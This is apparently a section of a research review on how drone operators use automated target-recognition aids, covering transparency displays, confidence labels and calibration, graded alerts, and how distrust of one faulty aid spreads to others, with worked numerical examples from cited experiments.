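An operator can check a mark faster if the display shows which details led to it. About half of the experiments on this kind of transparency follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model draws on Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, works out what they mean and then anticipates what will happen next (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*).

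### From a box to a prediction

The model has one level for each of these steps. Level 1 is what the aid is doing or proposing, level 2 is why, and level 3 is what it predicts will follow, including how uncertain the prediction is. For a target mark, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | A red box around a vehicle, with the label "hostile tank" |
| 2 | A line along the gun barrel with its estimated length, the shortest barrel that counts as hostile, and a note that a tree hides the back of the hull |
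| 3 | A strike would take 40 seconds, would leave the road unwatched for three minutes and could damage a farmhouse nearby |

Suppose the "barrel" is really a pole leaning against a friendly tank. An operator who sees only the box has to think of comparing barrels. The line at level 2 draws the operator's attention to the pole, and one glance may be enough to reject the mark. Level 3 adds nothing that helps identify the tank, but the farmhouse makes a mistake more serious, which gives the operator more reason to check.

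Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, notes that Chen and colleagues thought showing only levels 1 and 3 might be enough when time is short. That could work for choosing a route, but it seems a poor combination for a target mark, because the operator would learn what a strike would do without getting any help in deciding whether the vehicle is hostile.

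### Reasons for choosing a vehicle or plan

The main experiments with several vehicles tested aids that recommended plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and the aid proposed a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At each level, the aid's first choice was wrong in three missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

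Participants performed better and trusted the aid more as transparency increased, with no increase in workload or response time. But each transparency level included only three wrong recommendations, so a participant's rate of correct rejections had to be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The experiment therefore measured rejection much more coarsely than acceptance.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, in which participants defended a base. One display showed only a map with the vehicles and their proposed routes. A second added the aid's reasoning, and a third included both the reasoning and the uncertainties in the plans. Participants performed better with the fuller displays, and their trust matched the aid's accuracy more closely. They did not rate their workload significantly higher, but they took longer to respond,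 probably because they had more to read.

Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) also used an adviser called the Recommender, which offered two plans based on how quickly a vehicle could reach and search an area and how much fuel it would use. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that people judged its proposals more accurately when they had more information about its reasoning.

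Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work that met their criteria. In six of them, participants responded to an aid's proposals. Three of these six found that transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more wrong ones, and one found no effect on either. None of the six found a change in workload. One found longer response times, two found shorter ones and one found no effect.

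### Showing the calculation

Gegoff and colleagues combined two levels of transparency with the two levels of reliability described earlier, 65% and 90%. At medium transparency, participants saw bars with the Recommender's final scores for the two vehicles, and a table that labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on travel time, fuel and discoverability. At high transparency, 96 of the 193 participants saw the same information, but the bars also showed how the Recommender had reached its scores, with a symbol for each hazard it had taken into account and the number it had added or subtracted.

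| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejection, 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

Under medium transparency, participants accepted correct advice less often from the poor aid than from the good one. Under high transparency, the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent people from rejecting correct advice just because the aid is often wrong.

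The scoring makes this conclusion less certain, because a correct acceptance also required a correct judgement of the Recommender's information. Someone who followed good advice but misjudged the information counted as a failure. High transparency directly helped with that judgement, because the bars showed no symbol for a hazard that the Recommender had overlooked. Some of the rise from 88% to 94% may therefore come from better judgements about the information rather than greater willingness to accept good advice.

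Gegoff and colleagues found the same or stronger effects when they repeated the analysis on only the 90 missions that were identical in both reliability conditions, so the mix of missions is a less likely explanation.

The time saved could matter as much as the accuracy. In the earlier example, four drones sent eight alerts a minute and each check took eight seconds, so the operator could never catch up. If a good display of the aid's reasons cut each check by a quarter, as in this experiment, checking would take 48 seconds of each minute and the average wait would be 12 seconds. But if reading the reasons lengthened each check to ten seconds, an operator with only three drones would keep falling behind.

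Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants became faster because the display used symbols and bars, while most earlier displays relied on text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how much information the simplest display gave.

### More agreement without more rejection

High transparency did not help people reject wrong advice from the more reliable aid, although Gegoff and colleagues had expected it to (see the table). Under high transparency, participants correctly rejected 65% of the wrong plans from the 90% reliable aid and 76% of those from the 65% reliable aid. Under medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference.

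The evidence for that gap of 11 percentage points is fairly weak. Across all four groups, neither transparency nor reliability had a significant effect on correct rejection, and there was no significant interaction between them. The comparison that reached significance (p = 0.02) evidently used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. Participants with the 90% aid also saw at most 12 wrong plans in 120 missions. It is safer to conclude that the extra information had no clear effect on correct rejection than that it made it worse.

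*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It combines two new experiments with the Recommender and four earlier ones by the same group. The low-transparency display showed how the Recommender weighted each quality of the vehicles, and the high-transparency display added its calculations. On average, high transparency increased correct acceptances but not correct rejections. People also made correct decisions faster, rated their workload lower, trusted the aid more and became more inclined to agree with it.

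The first new experiment avoids the problem with the earlier scoring because it scored acceptance only by whether participants chose Plan A when it was right. The 73 participants accepted 88% of correct recommendations under low transparency and 92% under high transparency. Higher transparency did not increase correct rejections, nor did it significantly change participants' ability to tell good advice from bad (d′).

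When an aid is usually right, people can score better just by agreeing with it more. The Recommender in this experiment was right 80% of the time. If an operator becomes five percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, then among 100 recommendations they accept four more correct ones and one more wrong one. Their overall accuracy rises by three points, although they are no better at spotting errors. The change does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

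People's sensitivity improved on average across the six experiments, so more agreement with the aid doesn't fully explain the results. But the improvement came from accepting more good advice. All six experiments came from one research group and used nearly the same task, so they don't settle whether other displays would expose errors better. The three experiments in the review that found more correct rejections suggest that some can.

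The experiments may differ in how often the aid was wrong. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment it was wrong more than a third of the time, so participants had good reason to study its reasoning. The earlier rule for checking gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that the reasons reveal 80% of errors, that catching an error is worth 100, and that studying the reasons means neglecting other work worth 10. Studying them is then worth 28 on average if the aid is wrong 35% of the time, but only 8 if it is wrong 10% of the time. In the second case, a sensible operator would skip the reasons because the neglected work is worth more.

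This would explain why participants with the more reliable aid made poorer use of the extra information. Their correct decisions were also the fastest, as we would expect if they looked at the reasons only briefly. But Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether participants ignored the information or looked at it without understanding it.

The design of the display may also have made errors hard to notice. When the Recommender left out a hazard, the participant had to notice that a symbol was missing. When it got a number wrong, the participant had to compare that number with one on the map. The software put a green outline around the bar of whichever vehicle it had calculated to be better, even if the calculation was wrong, so the conclusion was much more conspicuous than the error behind it. A display that listed every hazard on the route and crossed out the ones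 the aid had omitted might work better, provided that some other part of the system had information about them.

### Reasons on request

People may study an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. To test this, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between low and high transparency on each of 50 missions, and compared the results with those from missions where the experimenters had chosen.

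Participants in the first experiment asked for high transparency on only 39% of missions, and the 88 participants in the second asked for it on only 43%, even though the extra information appeared at once and hardly cluttered the screen. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 participants never asked for it, and 16 asked for it every time.

Participants tended to ask for the extra information when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they had six seconds to look at the hazards and weightings, then rated the difficulty from 1 to 10 before making their choice. They gave an average rating of 5.5 to missions where they went on to ask, and 3.9 to the others. Getting a high-risk mission wrong reduced their bonus more, but this had no significant effect on how often they asked.

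Participants were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they had either display all the time. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they had to choose. This increase did not appear in the second experiment, which had a simpler procedure.

A drone operator who opens the aid's reasons only for difficult images could miss its errors on images that look clear, such as one of a good decoy. Participants in the first experiment had to decide whether to ask for the reasons before they saw the recommendation, so a suspicious recommendation couldn't prompt them to ask. In the second, participants could see the recommendation first and ask at any time, but this didn't lead to more correct rejections either.

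Practice may matter more than choice. In the second experiment, the two fixed displays produced similar results in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, people using the high-transparency display accepted more correct recommendations, were better at telling good advice from bad and decided faster than people using the low-transparency display. The comparison involves only 58 people, but it suggests that short experiments can underestimate how much a detailed display would help a trained operator. Rejections of wrong advice showed no reliable improvement, so it is unclear whether more training would increase them.

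### When the extra information gets in the way

The clearest negative result in the review comes from Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in three experiments. In the first two, the software controlled individual components, and the displays showed, next to each component, what the software was doing. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and reported a lower workload.

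In the third experiment, a single program started up the whole plant from cold. Two additional displays showed the program's current step, its completed steps and any alerts. The operators did no better at reaching their goals and became worse at noticing deviations and verifying information about the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had too little capacity to watch both the plant and the program, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

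The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the position of the information, so it cannot show which change hurt performance. Either would be a concern with several drones. A panel of reasons beside four camera views gives the operator a fifth thing to look at, and reading about a marked tank takes time away from searching for unmarked ones. A line drawn on the tank's barrel would at least keep the operator looking at the image.

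More detail isn't always better. Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments and found that information about an aid's reasoning generally improved performance. But in two of them, both by Wright and colleagues, adding still more information made performance worse. In another, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people understood the situation better when the display included the aid's reasoning and predictions, but not when it also included uncertainty.

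Only four of the 17 experiments in the review used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those four the participants were ordinary drivers. Twelve used students or other members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues could compare only the direction of most results, because some of the papers gave little statistical detail. The review's favourable overall findings therefore provide little evidence of how much military operators would benefit.

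### Reasons for a mark in an image

Most of the aids in these experiments recommended vehicles or plans whose merits a designer can list, such as travel time and fuel consumption. The display also accurately reflected each planted error, so if the Recommender did not account for a thunderstorm, the thunderstorm's symbol was missing.

A neural network that recognises tanks has no such list. It turns the pixels into a score through millions of small calculations, none of which needs to correspond to "barrel length". Designers therefore have to use an additional method to produce an explanation, and that explanation may describe the network's behaviour badly. For example, a second model that writes a justification for the label "hostile tank" could mention a long barrel and a turret for almost any tank, even if the first model had responded to something else.

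Chan describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014) that came closer to this problem. Participants classified targets with no aid, with an aid that proposed a class, or with an aid that also displayed its reasoning. They performed better with greater transparency, but took longer and reported a higher workload. The display with reasoning contained far more information than the other two, and participants thought more training would have made them faster and more accurate. Stowers and colleagues found a similar trade-off with plans.

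In a simulated intelligence and reconnaissance task by Rovira and colleagues (2014), also summarised by Chan, people performed better when they could see the contextual information behind an aid's decision. The benefit appeared only when they had a lot to do. This result is encouraging for operators with several drones, although contextual information can be easier to list than the visual features of a tank.

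A common way to explain image recognition is a *heat map*, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the score. One simple method covers a small square of the image, runs the network again and records how much the score falls. It repeats this for every part of the image, then colours the squares that made the biggest difference. The map shows which parts of the image the network relied on, but not how it interpreted them.

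Heat maps should be most useful for showing when the aid has relied on something other than the target. If the coloured area lies on tyre tracks beside a truck, the operator can see that the aid responded to the tracks. If the aid confuses a friendly tank with a hostile one, however, the colour may lie on the turret and barrel, just as it might for a correct label, so the map would not reveal the error.

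How much the operator should make of a map depends on how often it looks odd for false marks and for correct ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the colour lies mostly outside the marked object for 30% of false marks and 5% of correct ones, and that the operator rejects every mark with such a map. These are the results for the two sets of 1,000 objects used earlier:

| | 20 targets in 1,000 | 500 targets in 1,000 |
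|---|---|---|
| False marks rejected | 15 of 49 | about 8 of 25 |
| Correct marks rejected | 1 of 18 | about 23 of 450 |
| Remaining marks that are right | 33% | 96% |

When targets are rare, an operator who rejects marks with odd maps removes 15 false marks and loses only one target, but when half of the objects are targets, the operator rejects about three correct marks for every false one. An odd map over a vehicle park is therefore a reason to look more closely rather than to reject the mark.

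A normal-looking map is only weak evidence that a mark is correct. In the first set, it raises the chance from 27% to just 33%, because most false marks have normal-looking maps too. An operator who treated such a map as confirmation would accept two false marks for every correct one. The vehicle experiments give some reason to expect this mistake, since people who saw more of the aid's reasoning became more inclined to agree with it.

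People may, however, find a visual mismatch easier to spot than a wrong number. A participant who missed a four-minute error in a travel time might still notice at once that a "barrel" was a pole. A useful test would show people the same correct and false marks with and without a heat map or highlighted features, and count how often they accepted each type of mark. It should also include a group given heat maps taken from other images. If those maps raised acceptance as much as the real ones did, the real maps would be making people more willing to accept marks without helping them tell which were correct.

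## Telling the operator how reliable or confident the aid is

A designer can tell the operator how likely the aid is to be right without giving the aid's reasons. The simplest way is to give a single figure for all images during the operator's training, such as "right 80% of the time". The software can instead show its confidence in each mark, perhaps 95% for a tank in the open and 65% for a half-hidden truck. A graded alert is a coarser version of this, with a red box for a probable target and a yellow box for a possible one.

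### What "80% sure" should mean

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the aid is right. Of 100 marks labelled "80% sure", about 80 should be targets. If only 55 are, the aid is overconfident. Checking this requires finding out what was really on the ground for many marks. Even a calibrated aid could easily be right on anywhere from 72 to 88 of 100 such marks, so 100 marks are too few to reveal a small error.

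To be useful, confidence figures have to be higher for targets than for everything else, as well as calibrated. Software that labelled every object in the earlier example "2% likely to be a target" would be perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 1,000 objects are targets, but it would be no help in finding them.

### One figure for the whole aid

Some of the research closest to target recognition concerns aids that help soldiers tell friends from enemies. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. A soldier who knows that "unknown" means an enemy 90% of the time needs less visual evidence before firing than one who knows the figure is 60%.

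Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people adjust their readiness to fire to suit the aid's reliability. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then built the reliability information into the aid's display.

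Knowing about a flaw in the aid doesn't always help operators. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 people an aid whose position data were ten seconds old. The delay led to more false alarms, and participants leaned towards engaging whether or not they knew about it. A friendly soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second would be 15 metres from the position shown on the display. Someone who knows about the delay still doesn't know which way the soldier went, so they can only become more reluctant to fire at anyone near a friendly marker.

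Which reliability figure operators are given also affects how they use the aid. In *Not All Information Is Equal* (2020), Du, Huang and Yang had 60 people search for threats in a simulated surveillance task, using an imperfect detector, while also doing a tracking task. Participants who knew the detector's overall likelihood of being right, or its predictive values, used it more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates.

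Hit and correct-rejection rates are especially misleading when targets are rare. In the earlier example they are 90% and 95%, yet only 27% of the alerts are correct. The aid's overall reliability of 94.9% would mislead people just as badly, so Du and colleagues' favourable result for overall likelihood may not hold when targets are rare.

### Confidence in each recommendation

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested showing an aid's confidence and reasons together. They gave 131 students 200 missions with the Recommender, which proposes one of two uncrewed vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Each student did half of the missions with a display that showed only how the Recommender weighted each quality of the vehicles, and half with a display that also showed the Recommender's calculations.

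For 67 of the students, the Recommender also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". In training, the students were told that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were perfectly calibrated, because in each block of 100 missions the Recommender was right in 45 of the 50 "highly confident" cases and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| | Weights only | Weights and calculations | Weights only, with confidence | Weights and calculations, with confidence |
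|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Seeing the calculations helped students tell good advice from bad, sped up their correct decisions, lowered their workload and increased their trust in the Recommender. As in the group's other experiments, the gain came from accepting more correct advice, not from rejecting more wrong advice. Confidence information had no significant overall effect on any measure.

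The students did pay attention to it, though. These are the results for the students who saw the labels, averaged over the two displays:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| All decisions that were right | 82% | 88% |

(The last row follows from the first two and the number of missions of each kind.)

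Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that there was no overall effect because the two labels were equally common and their effects cancelled out. That explains why the students didn't agree with the Recommender more or less often on average, but not why their accuracy didn't improve. Someone who uses the labels well should agree more often with one label and less often with the other, and so make fewer mistakes.

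Signal detection theory shows how much the students could have gained from the labels. Suppose a student's own assessment of a recommendation has a d′ of 2, close to the values measured, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without labels, the student should reject the advice only if the evidence against it is stronger than 3 to 1. With labels, the threshold becomes 1.5 to 1 for "somewhat confident" and 9 to 1 for "highly confident". This raises the best possible accuracy from 87.3% to 88.8%, and an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting such a small gain. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can't use confidence information, but it suggests that they have little to gain from it when they have time to assess every case themselves.

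The students came close to the ideal adjustment for "somewhat confident" recommendations but made only about half the ideal adjustment for "highly confident" ones. Accepting all of the "highly confident" recommendations would have made them right 90% of the time, slightly more often than they were. An ideal user would have rejected only about 46% of the wrong "highly confident" recommendations, so the fall in correct rejections from 74% to 64% does not show misuse. If accepting a wrong recommendation were much worse than rejecting a correct one, as with a weapon strike, the ideal user would reject far more.

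A second explanation is that the labels meant different things in the two experiments. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose work Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. A low-confidence label was a good reason to do the opposite of what the aid advised, and some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. With the Recommender, even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a student who couldn't assess the mission should have accepted the advice whatever the label.

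Tatasciore and colleagues also point out that their students had no other task, unlike the participants in studies where graded information helped. For drone operators, this is probably the most important explanation. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations with the same mix of labels, has time to check half of them and always spots an error when checking. Checking 50 at random would miss about 12 of the 25 errors, while checking all the "somewhat confident" ones would miss only five. The label helps far more when the operator uses it to choose what to check than it did when students used it to weigh evidence they had already seen.

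The confidence labels didn't make the fuller display more valuable, although the researchers had also expected low confidence to prompt students to check the Recommender's calculations. If anything, adding the calculations raised the acceptance of correct advice slightly less in the labeled group, by four percentage points, compared with six in the group without labels. Perhaps the students already studied the calculations as closely as they were going to, since they had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do.

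### Alerts in more than one grade

The same argument applies to alerts. In the earlier example with two thresholds, 60% of the 25 strong alerts were right, but only 7% of the 42 weak ones. Grading the alerts would let a busy operator know which ones could wait, even though the software would be no better at detecting targets.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people did better with graded alarms than with two-state alarms. Tatasciore and colleagues give "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high" as example grades. The participants had another task to do at the same time, so a middle grade could have helped them judge when it was safe to finish what they were doing.

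Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, found no such benefit in four experiments with cockpit warnings about other aircraft. A low warning threshold harmed participants' performance on tracking and memory tasks, and replacing two-stage alerts with three-stage ones did not make up for this.

One possible reason is that a grade can save the operator from checking a weak alert, but not from being interrupted by it. Colcombe found that sounds tended to draw attention to the warning quickly, to the detriment of the other tasks. If each interruption takes three seconds to recover from and each check takes eight, checking all 67 alerts would take 737 seconds. An operator who used the grades to skip the 42 weak alerts would still need 401 seconds, including 126 to recover from the interruptions by those weak alerts. Showing the weak alerts silently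 would remove most of those 126 seconds.

Whether a middle-grade alert can wait may also matter. A pilot can hardly ignore a possible collision, so learning that an alert is weak may not save a check. A drone operator can usually leave a possible truck in a field for later. But the two lines of research differ in so many other ways that it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

Graded alerts have also been tested in a task with several drones. In the surveillance task described in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), participants controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while an aid helped them detect threats. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) compared two-state and graded alarms in this kind of task and found signs that grading reduced the "cry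 wolf" effect, in which trust drops after false alarms. A plausible reason is that operators are not surprised when a weak alert turns out to be wrong. This finding is about trust, though, and operators can keep trusting an aid without finding more threats.

### A live threat estimate for soldiers

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, added a confidence display to a target marker. In virtual reality, 36 active-duty soldiers watched a figure walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away and judged from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy. They also watched nearby windows for a civilian. A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, the software also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten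 dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The 29 soldiers included in the analysis misjudged 40% of the distant figures and 30% of the near ones. There was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the displays may have changed which errors the soldiers made. When soldiers called a distant figure in unmixed camouflage an enemy, they were wrong 18% of the time if they saw only the box, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. Gardony and colleagues interpret this to mean that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see, and that this trust overrode their usual caution about calling someone an enemy.

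If that is right, the display removed a habit that protects friendly soldiers without making anyone more accurate. But the estimates are very uncertain. The ranges for the box and the dots overlap, and the range printed for the bar doesn't include its own estimate of 39%. The soldiers also responded in just 3.3 seconds on average. A figure walking briskly covers about six metres in that time, so for distant figures the soldiers were probably acting on the threat estimate when it was still near its least accurate. A display that stayed blank until the estimate was accurate enough might have worked better, though it would have slowed responses.

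### Confident and wrong on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how often the aid would be right at each level of confidence. A real recogniser's confidence is based on its training images, and can become badly wrong when the drone flies somewhere unlike the places in those images.

This can happen even if every object looks familiar. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on images in which half of the objects are targets. "80% sure" then means that the evidence favours a target by 4 to 1. Where only 2% of objects are targets, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 49, so only about 8% of the marks labelled "80% sure" would be targets. Even "99% sure" would be right only 67% of the time. The software could correct its figures for the new base rate, but only if someone had a reasonable estimate of it.

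Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. A simple classifier trained only on tanks, trucks and cars divides its 100% among those three. Given an image of a combine harvester, it may report "95% tank" because the harvester looks much less like a truck or a car. Gardony and colleagues note that current target classifiers perform poorly in such open settings, where the training images can't cover every object that will appear. They describe two possible remedies. The software can estimate the uncertainty caused by gaps in its training, then either withhold the label or show that uncertainty to the user. An operator would benefit from knowing whether a figure of 60% reflects a blurred image or an unfamiliar object, because flying closer would help with blur but might not help the software classify an unfamiliar object.

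Adjusting the confidence figures before deployment doesn't solve this. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration got worse as test data became less like the training data, even when they had corrected the models' figures on familiar data. Combined predictions from several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated, presumably because the networks tend to disagree about things none of them has seen.

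Common accuracy measures don't reveal the problem. Mean average precision depends only on the order of the detector's confidence scores, so raising them all by the same amount wouldn't change it. The drop in precision that Eker and colleagues measured on unfamiliar infrared images therefore doesn't show whether the detector's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

A threshold offers a rough check on whether the scores are calibrated, because if they are, the share of reports that are right should be at least as high as the threshold. In the simulation by Sautenkov and colleagues, the lowest threshold for any type of incident was 0.55 and the median precision for wildfires was only 0.57, so the wildfire scores may well have been too high.

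An overconfident aid does more harm when the operator doesn't check its advice. Suppose the Recommender's "highly confident" advice were right only 60% of the time on new ground, and the students treated it as before. In every 100 recommendations, they would accept about 14 wrong ones, compared with 10 if the label had correctly been "somewhat confident". An operator who had learned to skip checks on "highly confident" marks would accept all 40 wrong ones. Yet a busy operator gains most from confidence labels by skipping these checks.

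The students received the correct answer after every mission, so they could have noticed such a change. A drone operator usually can't notice it, but could check a few "highly confident" marks on arriving somewhere new. If 90% of these marks are correct, there is only about a 1% chance that four or more out of ten will be wrong, whereas if only 60% are now correct, four out of ten will be wrong on average.

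## How one faulty aid affects trust in the others

An operator who finds that one drone's marks are often wrong must decide how much to trust the marks from the other drones. Under *component-specific trust*, the operator judges each aid by its own record, so only the faulty aid loses trust. Under *system-wide trust*, the operator treats the aids as one unit, and a fault in one lowers trust in all of them. Researchers call this loss of trust in the good aids the "pull-down" effect, or contagion.

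To test whether distrust of one aid spreads to the others, experimenters usually give one group a set of aids that all work and another group the same set with one aid made unreliable. If the second group trusts the working aids less than the first group does, distrust has spread. Experimenters can also check whether people in the second group treat the faulty aid differently from the working ones.

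### Two errors from one average

A simple averaging model shows what system-wide trust would do to an operator's judgement. It is an illustration and has not been fitted to any data. Suppose that the operator treats aid *i* as having the reliability

$$T_i = w\,r_i + (1-w)\,\bar{r}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the aid's own reliability, *r̄* is the average over all the aids, and *w* is the weight the operator gives to the aid's own record. Three drones have aids that are 95% reliable and a fourth has one that is 60% reliable, so the average is 86.25%.

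| Weight on the aid's own record | Good aids (really 95%) | Faulty aid (really 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (component-specific) | 95% | 60% |
| ½ | 90.6% | 73.1% |
| 0 (fully system-wide) | 86.25% | 86.25% |

Averaging moves every estimate towards the same middle value, so the operator trusts the good aids too little and the faulty one too much. The four estimates still average 86.25% in every row, so the operator's trust would appear perfectly accurate on a questionnaire that asked only about the drones as a group.

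Which of the two errors does more harm depends on how busy the operator is. This example applies the earlier rule for deciding whether to check, again with a check that reveals 80% of errors and a loss of 100 for each uncorrected error. Checking a good aid is then worth 4, but an operator in the middle row thinks it is worth 7.5. Checking the faulty aid is worth 32, but the operator thinks it is worth 21.5. An operator with little else to do, for whom a check means losing 5 in neglected work, will waste time checking the good aids. A busy operator, for whom a check means losing 25, will stop checking the faulty aid even though checking it is still worthwhile.

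Unlike an operator in the bottom row, an operator in the middle row at least knows which aid is worst and can check that one first. Suppose four drones each send 25 recommendations and the operator has time to check 25 of the 100. Checking only the faulty drone's recommendations would catch about eight errors, while spreading the checks evenly across the drones would catch fewer than three.

### From two gauges to eight

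The earliest studies found component-specific trust. Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and they could control each one by hand or leave it to the software. One subsystem sometimes failed and the other two never did. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) report in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that trust in one subsystem could change without changing trust in the others.

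Later experiments with aircraft-style gauges mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants steer in a tracking task that stood in for a drone flight while they watched two gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both into one overall value for the whole system, which would be the bottom row of the table above. In their journal article, usually cited as Keller and Rice (2010), the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, as described by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

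With only two gauges, a faulty aid is half of the system, so doubting the whole system is fairly natural. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also removed the steering task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Participants still showed system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may treat several aids as one when time pressure or a second task limits how they can use the automation. That may be part of the explanation, but Rice and Geels found the effect without a second task.

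Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid still depended largely on the system as a whole.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. Seven aids were perfect, and the eighth was either perfect or 70% reliable, with errors that were all false alarms or all misses. Both kinds of error lowered trust in the seven perfect aids. A conference paper with the same design, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), reports that false alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than misses did, for both compliance and reliance. The effect on reliance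 is odd because an aid that makes only false alarms is always right when it is silent, so it gives people no reason to doubt its silence or that of the other seven aids. But the effect fits the earlier finding that false alarms from a single aid can reduce reliance as well as compliance.

Plain averaging does not easily explain why the effect persists with eight gauges. The next table applies the model, with *w* = ½, to a set of aids in which one is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect.

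| Number of aids | Average reliability | Perfect aids treated as | Faulty aid treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 96.3% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 96.3% | 98.1% | 83.1% |
| 40 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 84.6% |

If people judged each of eight aids by the average reliability of the group, they would underrate the perfect ones by less than two percentage points, which should be hard to detect in their behaviour. Perhaps people give a faulty aid more than equal weight. Or perhaps even a small drop from perfect reliability matters a lot, because an aid that is never wrong needs no checking. If the second explanation is right, the problem is smaller for recognition aids, which are never perfect, than these experiments suggest. Comparing 95% reliable aids with and without a 60% reliable aid alongside them would help to settle this.

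### Four drones with target recognition

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report to the US Air Force, describes the most relevant experiment for drone operators. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets by themselves. Software labelled the vehicle in each photograph as an enemy or a friend. The student could accept the label without looking at the photograph, or first look at it for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, the labels from all four drones were always correct, while for others, one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time. Some students in each group knew every drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response, while the others had neither this information nor feedback.

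Students who had a faulty drone and no information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their photographs about equally often. Shaw interprets this as system-wide trust, but the students may have trusted the drones equally because they didn't know which one was faulty. They couldn't discover that a label was wrong unless they opened the photograph, and then they had 2.5 seconds to notice the error and remember which drone had made it.

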